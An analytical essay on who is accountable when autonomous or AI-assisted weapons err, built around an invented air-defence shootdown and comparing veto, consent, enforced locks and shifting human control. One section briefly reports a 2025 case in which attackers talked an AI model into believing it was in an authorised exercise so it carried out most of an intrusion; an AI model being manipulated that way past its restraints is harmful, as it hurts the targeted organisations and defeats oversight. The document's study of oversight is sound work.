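A crew can meet an 80% standard and still shoot down a friendly aircraft that it fails to recognise. An inquiry would probably start with the person at the console, who may have decided very little that day. Other people chose the standard, the threat profile and the countdown without this aircraft in mind, in some cases months earlier.

### The Pentagon's directive

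The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. A 15-second veto might be appropriate against drones but not against a building, and the phrase does not require a person to approve each shot.

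The directive also requires the display to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. If the system cannot keep an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires both approvals again.

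Much of what exception handlers do falls outside that review. A supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship or an occupied base against sudden or massed attacks needs no such approval if its intended targets are objects, such as missiles and drones. That exemption probably covers Aegis, Patriot and the invented air defence watch. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not seem to cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right.

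On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and the 2023 text is still on its website. A person quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. The memorandum's accountability clause lists obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention mistaken strikes.

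Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports on a revision of the military's targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

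### What the law of war requires

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so these duties apply to air defence crews. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

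Fewer precautions are feasible when an operator has less time, and sometimes a commander decides how much time the operator gets. An operator with 15 seconds can verify very little. If the commander could safely have allowed 60 seconds, choosing 15 may itself be a failure of precaution, even if the operator did everything possible in that time.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for war crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" wording comes from the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an honest mistake about a target generally isn't one, because the relevant war crimes require intent or,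 before some courts, recklessness.

In October 2015, a US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people. The military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement. The military concluded that there had been no war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

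State responsibility doesn't depend on finding an individual guilty. A state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, but only if there is a breach of the law. A state that took every feasible precaution before a mistaken attack may not have committed one. States can also pay compensation when no breach has been found. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Iran Air 655, without accepting legal liability.

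No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A UN group of government experts has discussed them for about a decade, and the UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding ban on fully autonomous ones. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, but a new treaty would bind states only after they ratified it. Separate informal UN exchanges in June were more relevant to the work of exception handlers. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers armed forces' use of AI to choose targets, decide how much force an attack needs and assess the danger to civilians.

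### One aircraft and five people

Suppose the invented air defence watch is guarding a coast at war. The countdown on the light aircraft runs out, the operator has not pressed the stop key, and an interceptor kills a pilot, a nurse and a patient. An inquiry finds that five people had a part in the shootdown.

A sergeant keeps the library of drone profiles up to date. Six weeks before the incident, another unit reported that a common light aircraft flew at speeds and heights inside the profile. The sergeant filed the note for the quarterly update, though a call to the commander would have taken a minute. The duty to take precautions falls on people who plan or decide on attacks, so it probably doesn't cover the sergeant. Military law can punish neglect of duty without any intent to harm, but whether the sergeant neglected a duty depends on the instructions. The sergeant failed to follow them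 if they said to pass on safety reports at once. If they said to process reports quarterly, the sergeant obeyed, and the inquiry should find out who chose that interval.

The engineer who developed the classifier had tested it on 50 light aircraft with dead transponders, and it labelled four of them as drones. The contract limited only how many drones the software could miss, so the four errors went into an annex, although the engineer could have put them on the first page.

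American courts are unlikely to hold the engineer's company liable. In 1988 the Supreme Court shielded suppliers of military equipment from lawsuits over design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed claims that families of the Iran Air 655 victims had brought against companies involved in building Aegis. It held that the companies owed no duty of care to people the military directed force against in combat. The annex would probably count as a warning under the 1988 test, so the company would be more exposed without it.

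The engineer might also have used AI to write some of the code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules that took effect in September 2026, under which development teams remain fully accountable for such code. That accountability is to the Pentagon and does little for the families of those killed.

The commander had changed the settings two weeks before the shootdown, after a drone hit a fuel store. The new profile was wider, and the countdown fell from 30 seconds to 15. The commander had read a one-page summary that gave the classifier's accuracy as 98%, but did not know about the sergeant's note or the engineer's annex. The commander did know that a civil airfield was nearby and that a wider profile would take in more kinds of aircraft, and could have asked which kinds or kept the old settings near the airfield.

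Among the five, the commander most clearly has the duty of precautions, because telling a system to fire at a class of target is a way of deciding on attacks in advance. Whether the commander breached that duty depends on what a reasonable officer would have done when another drone raid was likely. Command responsibility adds little, since no subordinate committed a crime. A second shootdown under the same settings would look much worse, because the commander would by then know what the profile did, and leaving it unchanged could amount to recklessness.

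The supervisor on watch had taken the airfield's call an hour earlier and knew the one fact that would have saved the aircraft, but was reading about the two doubtful tracks that the software had referred and reached the countdown with four seconds left. The law judges precautions by what was possible at the time, and it is doubtful whether someone who fails to veto a shot has "decided" on an attack at all. A disciplinary charge would be simpler to bring. If standing orders said to check every countdown, the log would show that the supervisor had not done so in time.

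The legal adviser had reviewed the engagement rules four months earlier, when the profile was narrow and the countdown was 30 seconds, and found them lawful. Nobody sent the new settings back for review. The protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but the commander decides, and an adviser who gives honest advice on the facts presented is very unlikely to be punished. The adviser could have written into the approval that it would lapse if anybody changed the profile.

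No one person had all three of the sergeant's note, the engineer's annex and the airfield's call. A sympathetic board could excuse each of the five, leaving only the state to answer. Between them, members of its armed forces knew that the profile fitted light aircraft and that a medical flight was in the air. It is less clear how far a court may combine what different people knew when it judges whether the state took feasible precautions.

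### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory develops behaviour that its makers did not write and its operators cannot predict. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be blamed for what it does, so society must either stop using these machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

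Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Sparrow starts from the principle that a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for each death, then considers who that could be. The programmers may have warned users about the weapon's limits, and they have less control over its choices the more autonomous it is. The officer who orders its use doesn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

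The light aircraft doesn't fit this argument well. The software applied a profile that people had written, and anyone who compared the profile with a list of light aircraft could have predicted the mistake. The unit that wrote to the sergeant more or less predicted it. That knowledge had not reached the person who needed it, a problem organisations had long before machine learning.

If the classifier instead retrained itself every night on the day's tracks, after a week of raids it might begin to treat a silent transponder as near proof of a drone. Nobody would have chosen that rule, and the engineer's test results would no longer describe the software in use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* makes this point about weapons that keep learning in the field, and adds that an enemy could distort what they learn from. In 2026, the Harvard law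 lecturer Bonnie Docherty raised with an Irish parliamentary committee the related problem of how anyone could hold operators or companies accountable "for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand", according to the Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*.

Even then, somebody decided to let the software retrain without a new test. People can be at fault for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will happen, as the owner of a dangerous dog can be without knowing whom it will bite. Sparrow considers a version of this reply, in which the officer accepts the risk that the weapon will decide badly, just as officers accept the risk of a stray shell. The objection is that the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to treat its choices as a risk the officer took.

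It can also be unclear who is responsible when a system does not learn. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks. The formation has scattered in the 20 minutes since aircraft spotted it, and the swarm starts hunting for single tanks nearby. If the swarm then breaks the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible. A time limit on the approval would remove much of the doubt.

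### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure even though they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The paper's main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

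A later civilian case partly fits. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver was at fault, and was also the only person criminally charged.

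The supervisor in the invented case is in a similar position. The missing key press has a time stamp and falls under a standing order, but nobody recorded the commander's failure to ask a question. Still, the supervisor knew about the medical flight, and a board could reasonably give that some weight. Elish describes where blame tends to go but doesn't settle how much of it an operator deserves.

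In the military cases, blame has sometimes fallen on people above the lowest level. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director at battalion level. The *Gettysburg* investigators faulted the ship's captain and said the admiral should have stopped the second shot. One of the 16 people disciplined over Kunduz was a general. The inquiries spent less time on whoever wrote the software's classification rules, with the possible exception of the British Tornado inquiry, which criticised the missile criteria.

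### Responsibility before the event

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the important decisions come before an operator sits down at the console. Every targeting system has to balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of attacking people who pose none. Santoro wants senior people to set that balance in advance, in line with doctrine and the law, because an operator under pressure would set it differently each time. He wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is drifting, not to second-guess individual shots.

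On this view, everyone who designed, bought, tested or deployed the system is responsible, in different degrees. Armed forces already distinguish mistakes from negligence and from deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same scale to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed the protocols in good faith bears less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault.

This account handles the invented case better than the idea of a responsibility gap does. The commander chose a balance when widening the profile, and an inquiry can judge that choice. The engineer's annex and the sergeant's quarterly update can each be placed separately on the scale. But Santoro's case against last-minute overrides assumes that the operator has no more information than the system, and here the supervisor also had the airfield's call. A rule against second-guessing single shots would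 have given up the best chance of saving the aircraft.

Settling everything beforehand also faces a legal objection. The law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this assessment is subjective, is made in situations that change quickly, and needs human judgement. A commander can make it in advance for drones over open sea, but doing so is much harder for a vehicle parked in a street, where the harm depends on who walks past.

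Grading blame can still leave nobody with a serious share of it. If each of the five made a small, forgivable error, the families may not see five small penalties as an answer for three deaths. Dividing responsibility this way may be accurate, but people who expect only a small share have less reason to make the extra telephone call.

### The approval button and the September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives with no legislative power, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions shaped by AI, and one said that an approval button does not demonstrate control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

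A button lets someone refuse, but control also requires time to consider refusing, information that could justify it, and a superior who will accept the refusal. The supervisor had the button and the information but only four seconds to decide.

The Pentagon says that humans make the decisions. An official told Bloomberg News that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. Lyngaas reports another statement, made to CNN, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command".

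Few people dispute that last point, since no court would try the software. The claim about the loop is weaker, because the directive does not require a person in the loop and Patriot's automatic mode fires unless somebody intervenes. The official and the witnesses are also partly addressing different questions, since the official says who makes the decision and the witnesses doubt that making it means much.

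The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill from July, would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force by an autonomous or AI-enabled system. For five years, it would also require someone to check each target against a source not generated exclusively by AI. The bill has not become law. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the most likely route for any such limits is the annual defence policy bill.

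The bill would not have helped the light aircraft, because it exempts systems designed to intercept weapons. Even without the exemption, the bill's list of responsible people would include the commander and the supervisor but not the sergeant or the engineer. A human-made database entry that has been wrong for years, like the one at Minab, would still satisfy the check against a second source.

### What an inquiry would need to see

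Gary Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, told CNN that an inquiry into a strike like Minab would consider whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. To judge that, investigators have to know what the person could see at the time. For the light aircraft, they would need records like these:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The settings in force, with who changed them, when and why | The commander widened the profile after the attack on the fuel store |
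| The software version and the data it received | Whether the same inputs produce the same label again |
| What was on the screen, second by second | "Drone" and a high score, with nothing about the airfield's call |
| How long each item was open | 11 seconds on a doubtful track, then four on the countdown |
| Recommendations that operators rejected, and their reasons | Whether earlier watches had stopped similar countdowns |
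| Options and alerts that the software did not display | Whether "light aircraft" had been its next-best label |
| Telephone and radio traffic | The airfield's warning |

With the settings and the inputs, investigators could replay the hour under the old rules. A 30-second countdown would have left the supervisor 19 seconds instead of four, and the narrower profile might have produced no countdown at all. A board could then examine the commander's choice as closely as the key press.

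Records from other watches matter as much as the record of this one, because the log of a single shot cannot show whether the supervisor was slow or the task was impossible. If most supervisors get to a countdown within three seconds, this supervisor was slow. But if nobody on any watch gets to one in under ten seconds while a doubtful track is open, the task was impossible as designed, and punishing the supervisor would change nothing.

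Reasons are harder to collect than times. A planner who rejects a target can type a sentence, but an operator facing a countdown has no time to, and a reason written after a disaster will probably favor its writer. A short spoken note at the end of each watch would be a workable compromise. If the software requires a reason only for refusals, approval becomes the easier choice, so operators should have to give reasons for some approvals too.

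Logs show what was on a screen but not what anyone took in. The systems on the *Vincennes* recorded a climbing airliner while its sailors reported a descending fighter. For AI agents, the record must include the sources the agent consulted and the memory it held at the time, because running the agent again later may give a different result. Crews may also speak less freely if anything they say can lead to a charge, so the US Air Force runs a confidential safety investigation separate from the one that can lead to discipline.

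The directive's policy section requires that the relevant staff be able to audit a system's technologies and data sources, but it doesn't list what a system must store. The Pentagon's operational test director sets standards for collecting data once a weapon is in use. How well this works in practice is uncertain. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled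 three of its 10 posts by February.

Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Adding a log costs least at that stage, before the contract fixes what the software will keep.

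## Would another division of work do better?

The contract that specifies what the software will record usually also specifies how it divides the work with its operators. In the invented air defence watch, the crew runs its drone defence by exception, so the software fires unless the operator stops it before the countdown ends. This is fast, and the coast stays defended even if the operator is distracted. But there is little evidence early on to justify stopping a shot, and clear evidence may come too late to use.

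Five other arrangements would ask for the human decision in a different way, move it, or do without it.

### Asking for consent

Under management by consent, the system would have shown the light aircraft with a request to fire instead of a countdown. The operator, busy with the two doubtful tracks, would have left the request unanswered, and the aircraft would not have been fired on. Cowen and Williams prefer consent except in what they call "delta near-zero situations", and would also insist on a person in the loop during testing, training and the first deployments of any system. They propose experiments on how expert planners judge computer-generated strike plans, as a step towards a planning aid, but report no results.

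The few direct comparisons with management by exception have conflicting results. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, review two studies by Ruff and colleagues in which one person supervised up to four simulated aircraft. In the first, operators using management by consent performed best and had the best situation awareness, but in the second there was no difference. Both studies automated flying, navigating and using the payload to the same level, so they can't show which of these tasks benefited from consent.

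Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, in which 12 people each supervised four drones, seems to point the other way. They treat the group that received recommendations as the closest match to management by consent, and that group did worst under the heavier workload. But the experiment didn't test management by consent, which is level 5 on the 1978 scale. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) explain in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that they left out level 5 because it resembled levels 4 and 6. The software they tested only suggested delaying attacks, and the operators still armed and fired the weapons by hand.

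The same experiment is better known for its warning about the veto arrangement. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target with a chat message, and eight times a participant destroyed the target anyway, seven of them under the heavier workload. The report's summary attributes more of these strikes to the veto arrangement than to the others, but the differences were not statistically significant, and people firing by hand from a text table also made more of these mistakes than the two middle groups. With three people per group and about three cancellations each in the harder session, each group had only about nine chances to make this mistake in that session.

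The pattern is still suggestive. Operators with the veto understood the current situation better than any other group, since the software had taken over most of their work, yet they let it attack cancelled targets. Like the airfield's call in the invented watch, the cancellation arrived separately from the countdown, and the operator had to connect the two. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons and more acceptable for reconnaissance.

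The main objection to consent is that people approve things they haven't understood. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either between goals within the instruction or between the instruction and how the flight deck's automation would carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting its behaviour.

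Better displays might reduce the problem, for instance by listing everything an approval will trigger. The study varied the conflict, the time pressure and the display, but not the division of work, so it doesn't show that a veto would have worked better. It supports the warning in Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a person in front of a machine doesn't by itself reduce risk.

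*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. These preferences aren't evidence of performance, but short time and high workload are common in a raid.

### Acting without approval inside a boundary

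A commander could also define a class of actions and let the software take them without a request or a countdown. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes this case for cyber defence. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first observed attack using it fell below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Defenders have AI tools that find flaws and write patches, but each patch then waits for a person.

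Suppose the first attack comes at a random time after disclosure, 24 hours later on average, and a review takes eight hours. The chance that the attack comes before the patch is 1 − e^(−8/24), or 28%. If the average falls to one hour, an eight-hour review is almost always too late, and even a 30-minute review is too late 39% of the time. These figures overstate the danger to any one network, because the tracker records the first attack anywhere.

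The article's author adds that the review may be worth little anyway, because reviewers lose the time the software saved if they redo its analysis, and otherwise approve its output without checking it. The author compares this to a Microsoft programme in which less skilled American "escorts" entered changes to government systems on behalf of engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. Approval of this kind adds delay without adding safety. Where genuine review isn't possible, the author wants the system either slowed down or openly described as autonomous and controlled accordingly.

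The article separates reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from effects that spread. Patching an isolated computer is reversible and its effects are contained, unlike a lethal strike. The author does not call for full autonomy in lethal decisions.

The boundary between reversible and irreversible actions is harder to draw than the example implies. A patch that somebody can undo in ten minutes is reversible on an ordinary day, but not if it takes down a radar link during a raid. An attacker who learns the rules could also stage false alarms to make the defence shut off its own services. A commander could respond by keeping the class small, storing the previous version of everything and suspending the permission during combat. These measures would need testing, and the author concedes that most of the autonomous systems armed forces are fielding or considering lack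 the evidence to justify trust.

### Moving the judgement earlier

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, think a final approval comes too late. By then the software has positioned forces and ranked the targets, and the human chooses from what remains. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they propose putting the commander's intent into the software before the operation starts, as limits and weights that shape every later step.

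Annett and Giordano describe a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components. The slow ones seldom change, such as the purpose of the mission and the policy limits. The fast ones are reactions to whatever has just happened. A weighting function sets how strongly each affects the system's behaviour, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. A commander might turn down the fast reactions near a civil airfield and turn them up in a mass raid. Annett and Giordano want to use fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of yes or no, so that control can shift gradually between person and machine.

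Unlike consent or a veto, this would guide the thousands of small choices that nobody has time to approve. But the article describes a design but reports no trial of it, and the design isn't yet precise enough to build. For example, the symbol S stands for the system's resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the graph's caption.

The harder problem is that somebody has to turn intent into numbers without knowing what will happen. The drone profile in the invented watch is already a judgement of this kind. The commander wanted to protect a fuel store without endangering civil aircraft, and the software received a range of speeds and heights. No weighting chosen two weeks earlier could have accounted for a medical flight with an electrical fault.

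Annett and Giordano seem to see the difficulty. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), which sets out an earlier version of the idea, included mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and records that an auditor can examine. Annett and Giordano also conceded that at higher levels of autonomy human influence falls "at the moment it matters most". In August, *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) let machines observe, interpret and carry out orders under human limits, but kept the decision for a person. Its authors call giving up that decision "an unacceptable exchange" of accountability for speed. Early limits with a late approval are more convincing than early limits alone, but they bring back the need to give a person time to approve.

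### A lock outside the software

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who researches authority over autonomous systems, points to a different weakness. In 2025, state-linked attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it then carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. Oktenli argues that a model shouldn't enforce its own restraints if an enemy can talk it out of them.

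Oktenli would put the check in a separate mechanism at the point where the software acts, preferably tied to hardware that the software can't control. The system would pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no approval arrived. How much it could do alone would depend on what the action affected. It might collect more sensor data or move to another position without asking, but using a munition near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's authorisation. The operator would face only four outcomes: the system acts, hands over to a person, holds or aborts.

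This differs from ordinary consent because the rule would hold even if the software malfunctioned or an enemy deceived it. Oktenli reports no trial, but locks on older equipment show both the appeal and the hazards of the idea. Aegis ships have a Fire Inhibit Switch. Patriot launchers in 2003 had a standby setting, but returning a launcher to "ready" removed the lock for every target at once. A lock that required approval for each named target would probably have saved the F/A-18.

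In missile defence, though, aborting can be the deadly mistake. Oktenli would presumably vary the rule with the stakes, so that a ship under attack in empty sea could fire without approval. The lock would then need accurate information about the stakes. A lock that relied on the database used at Minab would have classified the school as a military site, so a separate lock also needs separate information, as do the checks that Palantir added after the strike.

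Oktenli also warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result, which a check on single actions would miss. It is unclear how the proposal solves this. Tying permission to the target helps when the last step is a strike, because the lock can stop that step. It helps less when the harm comes from the sequence itself, for example when an agent's small changes to a sensor schedule leave one sector unwatched.

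### Shifting control as conditions change

A division of work that suits a quiet night may not suit a raid, so control could shift between people and software. The software might take over routine tracks as they multiply and hand them back as the raid thins out, or a person might take control when the software starts to make mistakes.

People under strain already do something similar by hand. Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded operators from their experiment. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. Software that took over the neglected drones might have helped both, though two cases do little more than illustrate the idea.

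Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, review several attempts to divide work flexibly between operators and automation. Automation that adjusted to the individual operator had more potential than automation tuned to a group's average. An interface that let one person switch among four modes of control, from manual to highly automated, showed promise, though participants wanted more freedom to combine the modes. When planning software revised its plans too often, operators' workload rose and the whole system did worse. Work can also shift to another person. In Porat and colleagues' own studies with experienced drone operators, a team generally did better than one person with the same number of aircraft, except where the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped.

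*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when to shift control between a human and an AI agent. Its central idea is that an agent's errors come in clusters, because an agent that has misread something builds on the mistake. In the model, each error therefore raises the error rate by an amount that fades with time. Suppose an agent makes one error an hour in calm periods, and each error adds three an hour to that rate, an effect that halves every ten minutes. Just after an error, the rate is four an hour, and half an hour later it is about 1.4. Two errors in quick succession push it to seven. In this model, it would be sensible for a supervisor to wait for a calm period before handing control back to the agent, even if its current work looks fine.

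Records from real coding agents are consistent with this. In 78 work sessions containing 52 errors, a model that accounted for past errors predicted the timing and type of later ones better than a model that didn't. A second dataset of 9,017 decisions, including 270 failures, gave a similar result. These analyses are exploratory, and some of the error labels are provisional.

They then tested the handover in a simulation they designed. A learning program chose when to switch between a careful, expensive human and a cheap AI, and scored points for progress, minus the costs of the work, the risk and each handover:

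| Who controls the simulated project | Score when the AI starts | Score when the human starts |
|---|---|---|
| One controller throughout | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Switching, with a memory of when errors happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |

Switching control with a memory of errors scored higher than leaving either the human or the machine in charge throughout. When the human started, though, switching without that memory scored lower than never switching. The best mix depended heavily on the assumptions. The human was in control 0.9% of the time when errors were half as contagious as in the main test, and 73.6% of the time when they were 1.5 times as contagious. Raising the human's fixed cost from 25% below its normal value to 25% above cut the human's share of control from 76% to 14%. Armed forces would need to measure both how contagious errors are and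 the human's fixed cost before they could apply these results.

The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of every error at once. A missed exception breaks that assumption, because the software appears to be working well while it is wrong, and a record without visible errors is the signal for giving it more control. The model has no emergency stop either. The supervisor sets how likely a handover is at each moment, so if handovers averaged one a minute, the chance of getting control within 15 seconds would be only 22%.

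The operator also has to be ready to take over. Barshi, writing about flight automation, observes that after decades of experience aviation still struggles to move people from being on the loop to being in it in time. If trouble triggers the handover, the operator takes over when the problem is hardest and they know least about it. Cowen and Williams propose that automation give up control gradually when it runs into difficulty, which would give the operator some warning. This won't help when the software is wrong but rates its confidence as high, because it won't detect any difficulty that would start the handover.

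### Agreeing beforehand what stays human

All these arrangements leave open who chooses among them. In an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Summers argues that allied governments should agree now on which judgements humans will keep making, before they fully integrate AI into targeting. Summers thinks Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at the pace of the Iran campaign, and should redesign it instead of dropping it. Summers also considers restraint a strategic advantage because it holds alliances together and keeps public support.

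According to the article, in British targeting practice a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Summers gives the example of a commander responsible for many coalition deaths who is in a compound near a site of great cultural importance and is about to leave for an unknown destination. A strike would be lawful, but it would almost certainly end the secret ceasefire talks the commander is taking part in. No rule settles the choice, which is a strong argument against expecting weights chosen in advance to settle it.

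Summers would still use software in these decisions. AI could point out relevant precedents and allies' sensitivities, or present legal, ethical and strategic arguments against each recommended target. Like any second check, such a system would need its own sources, and reading its criticism would take some of the time that the software saved. Summers regards such problems as design requirements and insists that investigators be able to trace how a system reached its result.

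Allies disagree about law and risk, so an agreement they could all sign might be as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The proposal is stronger on timing. If a government states before signing a contract which judgements people must make, it can require the supplier to provide the time and information for them, whereas a crew that receives the finished system can only work around its limits.

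### Which conditions favour which arrangement

The choice between the options depends mostly on how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, how often the software errs, and whether a person can detect the errors.

A shortage of time is easy to misjudge, because a force can create its own. Time is truly short only if waiting would do serious harm. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports a US Air Force ambition to strike 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave under four seconds for each. Defending against incoming missiles requires decisions that fast, but attacking most buildings does not.

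Being able to undo an action helps little unless someone notices the mistake in time. With the earlier penalties of 100 for an error and 5 for a referral, software should act alone only when its confidence is above 95%. If undoing an error cuts its penalty to 6, and people notice 90% of errors soon enough to undo them, the average penalty for an error is 15.4 and the software should act alone above 68%. If people notice only 20% of errors in time, the average penalty is 81.2 and the threshold rises to 94%, almost as high as for an action that can't be undone.

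Combining the four conditions gives 16 cases. The choices below follow from the arguments and evidence for each option, and some are much better supported than others. An error counts as detectable if the person in charge could recognise it in time from the information available.

| Time | Can somebody undo the action? | Are errors detectable? | If the software seldom errs | If it errs often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
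| Enough | Yes | Yes | No approval, with review afterwards | Shift control to a person while errors cluster |
| Enough | Yes | No | No approval inside enforced limits, with audits from other sources | A person decides, and the software only gathers information |
| Enough | No | Yes | Consent | A person decides, and the software only gathers information |
| Enough | No | No | Consent, after a check against an independent source | Don't use the software for this |
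| Short | Yes | Yes | No approval inside a boundary | Shift control to a person, or shrink the boundary |
| Short | Yes | No | No approval inside a small boundary, with enforced limits | An enforced stop |
| Short | No | Yes | Exception, within limits set earlier | An enforced stop unless a person approves |
| Short | No | No | Narrow target classes and limits set earlier | Don't use the software for this |

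Management by exception is the best division of work in only one of the 16 cases, where time is short, the action is final, errors are rare and the operator can recognise them. A drone raid over open sea may come close to meeting these conditions. An enforced stop would suit the area near the airfield better. The crew there most needs to spare light aircraft with dead transponders, and in the invented test the classifier labelled four of 50 (8%) as drones. With an enforced stop, the crew would have to accept that a real drone might get through.

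Minab belongs in the fourth row if the stale-record account is right. Requiring consent did not prevent the strike, because the people approving it saw nothing wrong. The fourth row's independent check might have revealed the error to them, and would probably also have been a feasible precaution of the kind the law requires.

The two "enforced stop" cases with little time work only if the crew can survive doing nothing. Against an incoming missile it may not, and no arrangement in the table is safe if the software also errs often. The crew then needs better sensors, a second independent defence, or enough distance from the threat to give it more time. Hill and Gerras's conclusion that human control of key decisions won't work in high-intensity war applies mainly to the rows with little time.

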